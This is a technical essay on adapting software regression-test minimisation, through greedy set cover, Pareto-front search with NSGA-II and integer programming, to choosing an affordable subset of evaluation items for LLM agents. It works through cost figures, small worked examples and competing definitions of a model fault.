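# Multi-objective test-suite minimisation as a model for choosing LLM evaluation items

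## Regression testing, LLM evaluation and the proposed correspondence

Regression testing means rerunning a program's existing tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. The tests that developers keep for this purpose form a regression suite. *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) represents each test as a triple of an identifier, an input, and the output that the program's specification requires. The developer runs the new version on the input and compares its output with the required one. Each mismatch is a failure, and the defect in the program that caused it is a fault. One fault can cause many failures.

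Teams that build on large language models (LLMs) similarly keep a set of tasks with rules for grading the answers, and rerun it after changing the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. Each rerun costs enough money that they would like to leave some tasks out. Software testers have worked on that problem for decades, and several research groups have proposed using their methods for LLM evaluation. Whether the methods are suitable depends on how closely LLM evaluation matches regression testing.

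### Three ways to run fewer tests

The simplest policy after a change is to rerun every test, which testers call retest-all. This tends to become impractical over time. Yoo and Harman (2010) noted in their survey, *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, that suites grow with the software while development cycles get shorter. The scarce resource is sometimes equipment rather than computing time. Rosenblum and Weyuker (1996), in *Predicting the Cost-Effectiveness of Regression Testing Strategies*, described projects whose tests needed a specially equipped laboratory shared by many organisations. A project might get a few hours there a week, typically in the middle of the night.

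Testers have three remedies. A small suite with five tests and six requirements, which Yoo and Harman take from Tallam and Gupta, is enough to show how they differ. A requirement is anything the tester wants exercised at least once, such as a statement or function of the program. Coverage is the share of requirements that a set of tests exercises.

| Test | Requirements it exercises |
|---|---|
| t1 | r1, r2 and r3 |
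| t2 | r1 and r4 |
| t3 | r2 and r5 |
| t4 | r3 and r6 |
| t5 | r5 only |

Minimisation permanently removes redundant tests. Here t2, t3 and t4 together exercise all six requirements, and no two tests can do so, so the tester may delete t1 and t5. The smallest sufficient set is easy to find among five tests but hard to find among thousands. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large suite, so testers use approximate methods.

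Selection chooses a subset of the tests for one run, and most selection techniques base the choice on what changed in the code. If a developer edits the function behind r5, the tester runs t3 and t5, the only tests that execute that function, and keeps the other three for later runs. The survey reserves the word "selection" for techniques that use the change. *Pareto Efficient Multi-Objective Test Case Selection* (Yoo and Harman, 2007) uses it more loosely, for choosing subsets that make the best possible trade-offs between objectives such as coverage and running time.

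Prioritisation keeps every test and puts the useful ones first, in case the run has to stop early. Choosing a subset is a different problem, as the toy suite shows. If the run stops after one test, the best test to have run is t1, which covers three requirements, while no other test covers more than two. If it stops after three, the best tests are t2, t3 and t4, which together cover all six requirements, while any three that include t1 cover at most five. No single order is best at both stopping points, so a tester who knows the budget in advance can do better by choosing a subset for that budget.

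### Items, graders and calls

An evaluation item is one task for a model or agent, together with the rule for grading the result. It is also called a "task", "instance", "sample" or "test case". An agent is an LLM that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a command line or file editor, and uses the result to choose its next action. The software that runs this loop is the agent framework, also called a harness or scaffold.

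SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 items for coding agents, shows what an item can look like. The agent receives a real issue report from a public software project, along with the project's code, and has to produce a fix. The grader then runs the project's own tests. Those that failed because of the issue must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. (Each item thus carries a little regression suite inside its grader. The counterpart of a software test is the whole item, and those inner tests are only the way of marking it.)

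Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a good answer that takes an unexpected form. A second LLM with a written rubric handles open-ended answers better, though it costs more and may grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. Human graders are slow and expensive, and teams use their grades as the standard for checking model graders.

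A call is one execution of one item by the model or agent, which Anthropic calls a "trial". For a quiz question, a call is one prompt and one answer. For an agent, it can take dozens of steps, each with at least one request to the underlying model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a call of 45 steps in which the agent made its only edit to the source code, the correct one, at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing, though the team pays for all 45 steps. Inference cost is the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), money and time that an evaluation's calls use.

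These costs are no longer small. Shi and colleagues report that one pass over SWE-bench Verified in the agent framework OpenHands cost $715, $760 or $935, depending on which of three frontier models was used. At Microsoft, Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, estimated that one full run of the Excel Agent's benchmark took about four hours and roughly $1,000 in tokens at retail prices. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, counted 3.44 billion tokens over six full runs of OpenHands on the 500 SWE-bench Verified items, or more than a million tokens per item in each run. Some benchmarks cost more to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a cost of up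 to $2,829 for a single frontier-model run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

A team may have to pay for the same evaluation many times, because almost any part of the system can change and each change is a reason to run the items again. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists the underlying model, the system and user prompts, the inference settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is), the ordinary code around the model, and external tools. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds the ranking method and the documents of a system that looks things up before it answers, and proposes a frozen suite that runs automatically after any major change. Providers also make changes the team did not ask for. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that they update their models, sometimes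 without explicit version numbers. Software testers have long had the same problem with components from other companies, whose internals they cannot see.

### A team with 500 items

Suppose a team has 500 items for evaluating its coding agent and edits the agent's prompt every week. A call costs $1.60 on average, so a full pass costs $800, which is within the range that Shi and colleagues report. The average is plausible for other agents too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports a total cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. Weekly passes would cost the team $41,600 a year, assuming one call per item and one candidate prompt per week.

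The team has $80 a week, which pays for 50 calls. Once a quarter, before a release or a switch to a new model, it also pays to run all 500 items, and it keeps every result.

There are more than 10^69 ways to choose 50 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. The OpenHands evaluation code can limit a run to a subset, such as 50 or 200 items, and Ayyad and colleagues found that it draws them at random with a fixed seed, so every run of a given size uses the same ones. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to balance the number of items and of repeated calls against their budget. The network says that which items to prioritise when money is short "remains an open question".

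### What corresponds to what

The proposal is to treat the team's problem as a regression-testing problem. Ayyad and colleagues explicitly do this for coding agents, and Vasilescu and colleagues describe their work with spreadsheet tasks as test minimisation. The correspondence is as follows.

| Regression testing | LLM evaluation |
|---|---|
| Program under test | Model plus prompt, with its settings, tools and agent framework |
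| New version of the program | The same system after a change, such as this week's prompt |
| Test: an input and its specified output | Evaluation item: a task and its grading rule |
| One run of a test | One call |
| Execution time | Inference cost: tokens, money and time |
| Results of earlier test runs | Response matrix: one row per earlier model or version, one column per item |
| Fault | Open: what is the defect behind a failed item, and do several failed items share one? |
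| Coverage | Open: what are the requirements, and how would anyone know that an item exercises them? |

The first row affects which remedy the team can borrow. When ordinary code changes, a tester can look up which tests execute the changed lines. A new sentence in a system prompt, however, enters every call, so the team has no list of affected items to select from. It needs selection in the looser sense, a subset that works well whatever the change turns out to do.

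The row for tests is less exact than it looks. Rothermel and Harrold's analysis assumes that the old version passed every test in the suite, so any failure in the new version is a new one. Anthropic recommends something close to this for what it calls regression evals, which should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. It separates these from capability evals, which start with tasks the agent mostly fails. An agent team's 500 items may well include both kinds.

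Muse and colleagues explain that the regression-testing meaning of a fault does not carry over by itself, because a new version of an LLM system can raise its overall accuracy and still fail items that the previous version got right. One newly failed item therefore does not establish that anything broke. Coverage is missing because, as Vasilescu and colleagues observe, nobody can measure it at the code level when the test is a plain-English request to a black box, and most researchers who compress benchmarks choose items that preserve scores or rankings instead.

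### The argument in five premises

In software testing, the justification for leaving out tests rests on premises about programs and tests, several of which testers have stated explicitly. The method carries over to LLM evaluation only if the same premises hold, at least roughly, for models and items, so matching names in a table do not by themselves justify leaving out 450 items.

1. *The team can write its aim as a function of the subset and estimate that function before the run.* A method can search for the best subset only if it can put a number on each candidate. In the toy suite the number is coverage: the subset of t1 and t2 scores 4/6, and the subset of t2, t3 and t4 scores 6/6. Testers would rather maximise the faults found, but, as Yoo and Harman say, they cannot know those until testing is over. Coverage serves as a surrogate, a quantity known beforehand that stands in for fault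 detection. The team with 500 items needs some such quantity too.

2. *Records from earlier versions predict the next one.* The tester computes coverage on the old version and uses it to choose tests for the new one. Rosenblum and Weyuker wrote that in their experience the relation between tests and the code they exercise changes very little during maintenance, except when developers add large new subsystems. The team's counterpart is its store of quarterly results. Vasilescu and colleagues use such a store as training data: each past version is a data point, each item is a feature, and the method learns which few items best predict the score on the full set.

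3. *Tests do not affect one another.* Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, put the requirement in two parts: no test should change another test's result, and the suite should give the same results in any order. Prioritisation techniques generally assume this. For the team it means that an item comes out the same whether 49 or 499 others run alongside it.

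4. *One run settles a test.* Rothermel and Harrold call the underlying condition the Controlled Regression Testing Assumption. When the tester runs the new version, everything that might influence its output stays as it was for the old version, except the code. A changed result then points to the changed code, and a second run would add nothing. The team relies on the same premise if it makes one call per item and reads a pass as "this week's prompt handles this item".

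5. *Costs are known, they add up, and they exceed the cost of choosing.* The tester needs the cost of each test in advance, and the cost of a subset has to be the sum of the costs of its tests. The saving must also be larger than the effort that went into finding the subset. Rosenblum and Weyuker take a formula for this from Leung and White. Let T be the full suite, S the subset, r the cost of running one test, and s the cost of the analysis per chosen test. Choosing pays if s × |S| < r × (|T| − |S|), where the bars stand for the number of tests. With 50 items out of 500 and $1.60 per call, the right-hand side is $720, so the team can spend up to $14.40 of analysis on each item it keeps.

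If all five premises hold, the team can use its quarterly records to work out which items give the most of what it wants for $80, run only those, and interpret each result exactly as it would in a full run. Some premises matter more than others. If one call is not enough to determine an item's result, the team can make more calls, at the expense of a larger bill or a shorter list of items. It is more serious if old records do not predict how the next version behaves, because the 50 chosen items may then be no better than the 50 that OpenHands would have drawn at random, and could be worse.

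## Choosing a test subset by Pareto dominance

Test-suite minimisation is a set cover problem. The weighted form starts with a list of requirements and a collection of tests, each with a weight and a set of requirements that it exercises. The task is to find the group of tests with the lowest total weight that together exercise every requirement. Hsu and Orso show in *MINTS* that even the simplest version, where every test has the same weight, is exactly set cover, which is why minimisation is NP-complete.

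Testers usually settle for the additional greedy algorithm. It starts with no tests. At each step, it divides the number of new requirements each remaining test would cover by that test's cost, then adds the test with the highest ratio. It stops when every requirement is covered. The word "additional" distinguishes it from a cruder greedy algorithm that ranks tests by their total coverage and so may choose tests whose requirements are already covered.

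The algorithm can pick more tests than necessary, as the five-test suite from the previous section shows. If all five tests cost the same, it picks t1 first, because t1 exercises the most requirements. That leaves r4, r5 and r6. No single test exercises two of these, so the algorithm needs three more tests. It never drops t1, so it ends up with four tests, when t2, t3 and t4 would have been enough.

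The additional greedy algorithm achieves full coverage at no more than roughly ln n times the lowest possible cost, where n is the number of requirements. (*Using Hybrid Algorithm For Pareto Efficient Multi-Objective Test Suite Minimisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2009) quotes this bound but mistakenly takes n to be the number of tests.) For a program with 6,000 statements, ln n is about 8.7, so the guarantee alone still permits a very wasteful suite. In experiments, the greedy algorithm usually does far better.

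Another limitation of set cover is that it requires full coverage, whichever algorithm is used. A tester who is short of time may prefer 90% coverage in half the running time.

### Dominance and the front

Before 2007, testers who cared about both coverage and the resources tests use generally merged them into one number, such as coverage per unit of time. In 2007, Yoo and Harman proposed keeping the objectives separate, using an idea from economics, where one allocation of goods improves on another if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In test selection, the objectives take the place of the people.

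Let f₁, …, f_M be functions that each give a subset of tests a score, with higher scores better. Cost enters with a minus sign. A subset S dominates a subset S′ if

- f_i(S) ≥ f_i(S′) for every i, and
- f_i(S) > f_i(S′) for at least one i.

A subset is Pareto-optimal if no other subset dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of scores that the Pareto-optimal subsets achieve, so two subsets with identical scores share one point on the front. Multi-objective test case selection means finding a suite's Pareto-optimal subsets for a given list of objectives.

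With coverage and running time as the objectives, a subset is on the Pareto front if and only if no other subset covers more without taking longer, and no other subset takes less time without covering less.

Yoo and Harman illustrate this with four tests, here called W, X, Y and Z, for a program with ten points to cover.

| Test | Points covered | Time | Points per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
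| W | 8 | 4 | 2.00 |
| X | 9 | 5 | 1.80 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Z | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |

The additional greedy algorithm takes W first and reaches 80% coverage at time 4. W misses two points. X covers both in 5 units of time (0.40 points per unit), Y covers one in 3 units (0.33 points per unit), and Z covers neither. The algorithm therefore adds X and reaches 100% coverage at time 9. But X and Y together also cover all ten points and take only 8 units.

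| Time | Coverage on the front | Subset | What greedy offers at exactly this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | Z | nothing |
| 4 | 80% | W | the same subset |
| 5 | 90% | X | nothing |
| 8 | 100% | X and Y | nothing |

The front also includes running no tests, at time 0 and coverage 0%. Greedy finds only one of the four useful points, and its other result, W and X at time 9, is not on the front.

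The difference matters to a tester with a fixed time budget. With 6 units, a tester who follows the greedy order runs W, cannot fit X into the remaining 2 units, and stops at 80% coverage. The Pareto front includes a subset that covers 90% in 5 units. With only 3 units, the tester cannot run the first test in the greedy order, which takes 4, although Z would fit and cover half the program.

Part of this is easy to fix. If the greedy algorithm skips any test that no longer fits the budget, it finds Z with a budget of 3 units. But with 6 units it still picks W and stops at 80%. With 8 units it picks W and Y and reaches 90%, although 100% was possible.

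The front also shows how much extra time each gain in coverage takes. Moving from W to X adds ten percentage points and takes one more unit of time. Adding Y to X gains another ten points but takes three more units. A tester can decide where to stop by comparing these gains, which is easier than setting the relative importance of coverage and time in advance.

### What a weighted sum cannot find

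Searching for the best subset under many different settings of those weights can miss parts of the Pareto front, and in the four-test example it never finds Z.

Suppose a subset's score is its coverage, in percentage points, minus λ times its running time, where λ is how many points of coverage the tester would give up to save one unit of time. The scores are 0 for running nothing, 50 − 3λ for Z and 80 − 4λ for W. Z scores higher than running nothing only if λ is below 16⅔, and higher than W only if λ is above 30. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so Z never has the highest score.

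A drawing makes the reason clear. With time on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical, the straight line from the empty set to W passes through 60% at time 3. Z is at 50%, below the line. A weighted sum can only pick subsets where the front bulges outwards, and at Z the front dips inwards. The other points are all reachable:

- running nothing wins when λ is above 20
- W wins when λ is between 10 and 20
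- X wins when λ is between 3⅓ and 10
- X and Y together win when λ is below 3⅓

Z is still the right choice for a tester with exactly three units of time, but trying more weights will not find it. The tester has to look for the subset with the highest coverage among those that take three units or less, or use a method that compares subsets by dominance.

### Can another subset beat greedy at equal cost?

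Greedy takes little compute, so it would be useful to know how close its results are to the front. The 2007 paper partly answers this in Proposition 1, which states that another subset may match the coverage of one of greedy's points in less time, as X and Y do in the example, but that no subset can achieve more coverage in the same time. If this were true, a tester could rely on greedy's coverage figures as the best achievable in the time each subset takes to run.

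The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the greedy algorithm picks a test with coverage c₁ and time t₁, but two other tests, with coverages c₂ and c₃ and times t₂ and t₃, jointly cover more in the same total time. The algorithm picks the test with the highest ratio of coverage to time, so c₂ ≤ c₁t₂/t₁ and c₃ ≤ c₁t₃/t₁. Since t₂ + t₃ = t₁, adding these gives c₂ + c₃ ≤ c₁. Two tests together cover at most the sum of what they cover separately, so the pair covers at most c₁, which contradicts the assumption.

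This argument is correct for greedy's first choice. It also implies that, apart from ties, the first choice is always on the Pareto front, because a subset that dominated it would need a higher ratio of coverage to time than any single test has. But the argument compares one test with a pair of tests, both starting from an empty subset, so it doesn't cover greedy's later points, which are totals that include every earlier choice.

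A small counterexample shows that the proposition fails there. Take three tests that each cost 1:

- A covers points 1, 2, 3 and 4
- B covers points 1, 2 and 5
- C covers points 3, 4 and 6

The greedy algorithm picks A, then either B or C, and covers five points at cost 2. B and C together cover all six points at the same cost. The same happens in the five-test suite at cost 3, where the greedy selection covers five requirements but t2, t3 and t4 together cover six.

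In the 2009 journal version, Yoo and Harman instead state the proposition for each single selection and prove it in terms of the coverage that a test adds to what is already there, which makes it true. Once the greedy algorithm has picked A, no group of the remaining tests with a total cost of 1 can add more than the one point that B adds. However, a tester who wants six points has to give up A, and the corrected proposition does not account for that possibility.

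If all tests take the same resources to run, the first k greedy choices are guaranteed to cover at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of what the best k tests could cover. For k = 2 that is 75%, and in the counterexample greedy selection covers five sixths as much as the best pair, or 83%. For k = 50 the guarantee is about 64%. It depends on two properties of coverage. Adding a test never reduces coverage, and a test never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it, since a requirement exercised twice counts once. A team that replaces coverage with another quantity keeps the guarantee only if that quantity has both properties.

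### How NSGA-II searches for the front

Yoo and Harman used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm by Deb and colleagues, to look for the points that the greedy algorithm misses. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. Here each candidate is a subset of the suite, stored as a string with one digit per test, which is 1 if the subset includes the test and 0 if it doesn't.

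The algorithm starts from random subsets and then repeats four steps.

1. *Make new subsets.* It cuts two parent strings at the same place and swaps their ends, then flips a few digits at random. The parents stay in the competition, so the algorithm does not lose a good subset merely because its offspring are worse.

2. *Sort everything into layers by dominance.* The first layer holds the subsets that no other candidate dominates. The algorithm sets these aside, finds the subsets that nothing dominates among the rest, and makes them the second layer. It continues until every subset has a layer.

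3. *Fill the next generation from the top.* It admits the whole first layer, then the whole second layer, and so on, until it reaches a layer that does not fit.

4. *Choose within that layer by crowding distance.* This measures how far apart a subset's two neighbours are, on each objective, as a share of that objective's range. The algorithm adds up these shares and keeps the subsets with the largest totals, because they stand in thinly populated parts of the front. The two subsets at the ends always stay.

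In the four-test example, suppose the algorithm must keep four of eight candidates: the empty set, Z, W, X, the pair X and Y, and three subsets that are not on the front, which are Y alone (40% at time 3), W and Y (90% at time 7), and W and X (100% at time 9). The first five form the first layer, so one of them must be dropped. The empty set and the pair X and Y stay because they are the ends of the layer. The neighbours of Z are the empty set and W, which differ by 4 time units out of a range of 8 and by 80 percentage points out of 100, so Z has a crowding distance of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The same calculation gives 0.70 for X and 0.65 for W, and the algorithm drops W because its distance is the smallest.

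The greedy algorithm chose W first, and nothing dominates it. NSGA-II drops W only because it has close neighbours on the front. In practice the population is much larger than four, but the example shows that the method is designed to produce a varied list of options at different costs.

### The 2007 experiment

Yoo and Harman compared a greedy algorithm with two genetic algorithms, NSGA-II and their own variant of it, which splits the population into separate groups. Four of their five test programs were small, with 374 to 726 lines of code and suites averaging 8 to 17 tests. The fifth, space, came from the European Space Agency and had 6,199 lines and suites averaging 153 tests. They drew four suites at random for each program and ran each genetic algorithm 20 times per suite.

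The requirements to cover were program statements. Cost was measured in instructions executed rather than clock time, which depends on the hardware and on whatever else the computer is doing. A tool called Valgrind ran each test on an emulated processor and counted the instructions.

The second round added a third objective, the share of known faults in the previous version that a subset would have revealed. Researchers had seeded these faults in the programs, and a public archive records which tests reveal each one. The greedy algorithm needs a single number to rank tests by, so in this round it gave equal weight to new coverage per unit of time and newly revealed past faults per unit of time.

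On the small programs, NSGA-II performed much better than the greedy algorithm. With two objectives, it found the complete front for all 16 suites in every run. The fronts had between 9 and 33 points, and greedy found between 2 and 8 of them. On one suite for the program `schedule`, the front had 11 points, and only two of the six subsets greedy produced were on it.

This was an easy test for NSGA-II, which could evaluate up to 25,000 subsets per run. A suite of 8 tests has only 256 subsets, and even a suite of 17 has only 131,072. Yoo and Harman found the true fronts by checking every subset, and a tester with a suite this small could do the same. The results on these small programs do show that the greedy algorithm's gaps occur in practice, not just in constructed examples.

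The result reversed on the program space. A suite of 153 tests has about 10^46 subsets, too many to compute the true front, so the comparison used a reference front, made by pooling all the algorithms' results and keeping the points that no other point in the pool dominated. The greedy algorithm produced between 117 and 121 points per suite. On three of the four suites, at most one of its points was missing from the reference front, and on the fourth, 92 of 119 were on it. None of NSGA-II's points were on the reference front for any suite, although its runs on space were more than ten times longer.

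With the third objective added, NSGA-II was again better on the small programs, and the greedy algorithm was again better on the program `space`. Yoo and Harman warn that the greedy algorithm may have benefited from the sparse fault records, and that the result may not hold for other objectives.

They advised running both kinds of algorithm, merging the results, and keeping only the subsets that no other subset dominates. Merging is straightforward because, judged by dominance, the merged list can never be worse than either original list.

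### Greedy as a starting point

In the journal version, Yoo and Harman followed this advice in a single algorithm by seeding NSGA-II's starting population with the greedy algorithm's subsets and an equal number of random ones. Because NSGA-II replaces a subset only when it finds a better one, the hybrid should do no worse than the greedy algorithm. They tested it on the program space and four widely used open-source tools (flex, grep, gzip and sed), with suites of 156 to 806 tests.

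The hybrid algorithm's gains over the greedy one were small. On flex it found about 52 points on average, compared with 46 for greedy, and on gzip about 24, compared with 21. Greedy had left a gap near the top of its curve on both programs, where the last bit of coverage required much more testing, and the hybrid found subsets within that gap. On grep, sed and space, the hybrid ended with the same number of points as greedy in all 20 runs. Its search took at most 20 seconds with two objectives, but up to 22 minutes with three, where greedy took about three seconds.

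All five fronts had an elbow, a point after which extra coverage suddenly takes much more computation. Subsets often reached the maximum for past faults before the maximum for coverage. This was especially clear on sed, where coverage kept rising past the elbow while the share of past faults detected hardly changed. A tester who saw that curve might reasonably stop at the elbow. But these were seeded faults, and Yoo and Harman leave open whether faults in other programs could be detected with as little computation.

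The hybrid did not improve on greedy for grep, sed and space. They also took this as a sign that greedy's results there might be close to optimal, though a later experiment gives a reason to doubt it.

### A search that keeps its candidates different

In *Improving Multi-Objective Test Case Selection by Injecting Diversity in Genetic Algorithms*, Panichella, Oliveto and colleagues (2015) suspected that genetic algorithms had performed worse than greedy algorithms because of genetic drift. After some generations, the candidates become so similar that recombining them produces nothing new, and large parts of the search space remain unexplored. Crowding distance only partly prevents this because it compares the scores of subsets, not their contents.

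Their algorithm, DIV-GA, adds two things to NSGA-II. The first is a more varied starting population. DIV-GA takes its starting subsets from the rows of a Hadamard matrix instead of drawing them at random. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. DIV-GA trims the table to size, and each row then defines a subset containing the tests marked +1. The starting subsets therefore differ from one another about as evenly as possible.

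The second addition works during the search. Every two generations, DIV-GA compares the better half of the current population with the better half from two generations earlier. It estimates the direction in which the population is moving using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in which a set of points varies. It then constructs new subsets in directions at right angles to that movement and replaces the worse half of the population with them.

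Panichella and colleagues tested DIV-GA on eleven programs, including all those from the two earlier studies, with suites of up to 13,583 tests. With two objectives, DIV-GA dominated most of the points found by the greedy algorithm on every program.

| Program | Greedy points left on the reference front, Yoo and Harman (2009) | Greedy points left on the reference front, Panichella and colleagues |
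|---|---|---|
| flex | 46 of 46 | 7 of 43 |
| grep | 77 of 77 | 9 of 70 |
| gzip | 20 of 21 | about 6 of 19 |
| sed | 32 of 32 | 3 of 33 |
| space | 116 of 116 | 3 of 119 |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the later study counted executed blocks of code instead of emulated instructions and used the full collection of 13,583 tests for the program space, where the earlier one used 156. The suites for the other four programs were nearly the same size in both studies. The most likely explanation for the difference in results is that a reference front contains only the best points found by the algorithms that contribute to it. In the journal study, greedy's only competitor was a search that started from greedy's answers, so the survival of greedy's points was weak evidence that they were close to the true front.

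The second column counts dominated points but does not show how far they are from the front. A subset that misses the front by a tenth of a percentage point counts the same as one that misses it by twenty points. Panichella and colleagues report that greedy's points were in some cases quite close to the reference front, and on sed the two algorithms scored the same on a measure of faults missed at a given cost. A tester choosing between the algorithms needs to know the size of the gap at their budget.

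Neither algorithm was consistently faster, so running time doesn't determine which to choose either. Greedy was usually faster with two objectives, taking 3 seconds on gzip compared with 31 for DIV-GA. On the two largest programs, bash and vim, greedy took about 40 minutes and DIV-GA took less than 20.

### Exact answers from integer programming

Genetic algorithms are not guaranteed to find the front, but an exact method is practical for some versions of the problem. Hsu and Orso translate minimisation into an integer linear program, in which each test has a variable o_j that equals 1 if the tester keeps the test and 0 otherwise. Each requirement becomes a constraint that the variables of the tests that exercise it must add up to at least 1. The program minimises a sum such as total running time, Σ cost_j × o_j. General-purpose solvers can then search for a solution and prove that no better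 one exists.

Their tool, MINTS, lets the tester combine several objectives with weights, or rank them, so that the second objective only breaks ties in the first. They tried it on 320 problems from eight programs, seven of them with between 1,052 and 5,542 tests and the eighth with 548. The subset always had to keep the full suite's coverage. The objectives were the number of tests, their running time, and how many of them had revealed a fault in the previous version. MINTS found an optimal answer to every problem in less than seven seconds. Set cover is still NP-complete, but that concerns the hardest possible cases, and these suites were evidently not among them. (The choice of solver mattered a good deal. MINTS passed each problem to six of them, and one failed to finish within four hours on 79 of the 320.)

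MINTS returns one answer for each set of weights or ranking, not a front, and if it uses weights it will miss subsets like Z. When the objectives are coverage and cost, the tester can avoid this by setting a budget, finding the highest coverage possible within it, and repeating this for a series of budgets. This works even where the front dips. Hsu and Orso mention that time can serve as a limit and coverage as a goal, but their experiments always held coverage at its maximum, so the solvers' speed on this version remains untested.

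Adding up each test's contribution works for running time, but it can count the same fault more than once. If two tests each reveal the same eight faults, MINTS counts sixteen. *Nemo*, a later framework, makes this objection to linear formulations in general, because what one test contributes often depends on which others are in the subset, so the true problem is nonlinear. *Nemo* converts the problem into a linear one before solving it. One standard conversion gives each fault its own variable, which can equal 1 only if the subset includes a test that reveals the fault. The solver then maximises the number of distinct faults revealed, rather than the number of detections. Maximising coverage under a budget requires the same conversion, which adds one variable per requirement.

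Fronts also become harder to use as the number of objectives grows. Hsu and Orso give a small example with four tests, each with a running time, a setup effort and a record of past faults. Eight subsets keep full coverage, and six of them are undominated on those three objectives. In the 2007 experiment, adding past faults as a third objective increased the front for one suite of the program printtokens from 33 points to about 66. With enough objectives, almost every subset is best at something, so dominance rules out very few and the tester still has to rank or weight the objectives.

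The team with 500 items has a simpler problem, at least on cost, because its weekly budget is already fixed at $80. If it has a single aim, it needs only one point on the front, the best subset that costs $80 or less, and it can look for that with a solver or a greedy algorithm that respects the budget. It would want the whole front if it had two aims that it could not put on one scale, or if it were still deciding how much to spend, since an elbow at $40 or $120 would be a good reason to change the budget. In either case it can put dollars on the horizontal axis, but it still has to decide what to put on the vertical one.

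## Faults, failures and the two aims of a smaller evaluation

Testers would ideally plot the number of faults found on the vertical axis. In ordinary software, the developer who repairs a fault can point to the line that was wrong. A language model has no such line, so the team can see that its agent failed an item but has to decide what counts as the fault behind the failure. That decision affects which 50 items are worth running.

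### Three candidates for a fault

Suppose 40 of the team's 500 items involve date arithmetic, and the agent fails all 40 because the code it writes always gives February 28 days. How many faults do these 40 failures represent?

The simplest count is 40 faults, one for each wrong answer. The team could also count one fault, because the wrong answers share a cause. A third option is to count a fault for each item whose pass probability, the chance that the agent passes it on a single call, has dropped since the last version. This gives zero faults if the agent already failed the date items last quarter, and 40 if it reliably passed them until this week's prompt.

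| What counts as a fault | The date items failed last quarter too | The date items passed until this week |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrong answer | 40 | 40 |
| Each group of wrong answers with a shared cause | 1 | 1 |
| Each item whose pass probability has dropped | 0 | 40 |

Filling 40 of the 50 places with date items serves the team well if it counts every wrong answer, but if it counts distinct causes, every date item after the first adds nothing. Counting causes works like coverage, with causes in place of requirements, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee from the previous section would apply. To use the algorithm, however, the team would need to know which items will fail, and why, before running them.

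Defining a fault as a drop in pass probability comes closest to the purpose of regression testing, because it excludes weaknesses that the new prompt didn't cause. A long-standing weakness with leap years, for example, is worth repairing but wouldn't count. However, a single call per version gives a poor estimate of a probability. This definition also counts 40 drops where the developer has one thing to repair, so a team that adopts it will still want to group the drops by cause.

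### Grouping wrong answers by cause

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) gives a method for grouping an image classifier's errors into faults. It describes each image that the classifier mislabels by 512 numbers, which an existing image network called VGG-16 computes from the image, along with the correct label and the label the classifier gave. A clustering algorithm then looks for dense groups, and each group counts as one fault. A network for reading handwritten digits mislabelled 1,215 of 10,000 test images, and the method found 85 clusters among its errors on the training and test images.

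Similar-looking errors need not have the same cause, so the researchers tried to fix the errors in one cluster at a time. They added 85% of a cluster's images to the training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the other 15%, all of which the original network had got wrong. For the ten largest clusters of one network, the retrained versions got 66.6% of these images right on average, but only 27.7% of the misclassified images in other clusters. For a second network, the figures were 69% and 29.8%. The gap is good evidence that images in a cluster tend to share a cause. But the clusters are not cleanly separate, because retraining on one also corrected more than a quarter of the errors in the others.

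An LLM team can run the same check without retraining anything, for example by adding a sentence about leap years to the prompt and rerunning the failed items. If 35 of the 40 date items now pass and few of the other failures do, the team can reasonably call this one fault. On this definition, a model fault is a group of failures that one change repairs while leaving most other failures in place. The definition helps organise repairs, but it can't directly guide the choice of items because the team can apply it only after the failures have occurred.

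*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, uses two surrogates to choose images before anyone has labelled them. It fixes the number of images and uses NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm from the previous section, to search for subsets that score well on both surrogates.

- *Uncertainty.* An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. The Gini score of an image is 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the labels. If the network gives one label 98% and another 2%, the score is about 0.04. If it gives two labels 50% each, the score is 0.5. The subset's uncertainty is the average over its images, and high scores tend to go with wrong answers.
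- *Diversity.* The VGG-16 features make each image a vector. If F is the table of these vectors for a subset, its diversity is det(FFᵀ), the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles span a square with an area of 1. If they point in almost the same direction, the area is close to 0, so a subset with near-duplicates scores badly.

The result is a front of uncertainty against diversity. DeepGD takes from it the subset nearest to an ideal point, which combines the highest uncertainty and the highest diversity found anywhere on the front. (Measuring a distance across two objectives requires a common scale, so this step brings back the weighting that a front otherwise postpones.)

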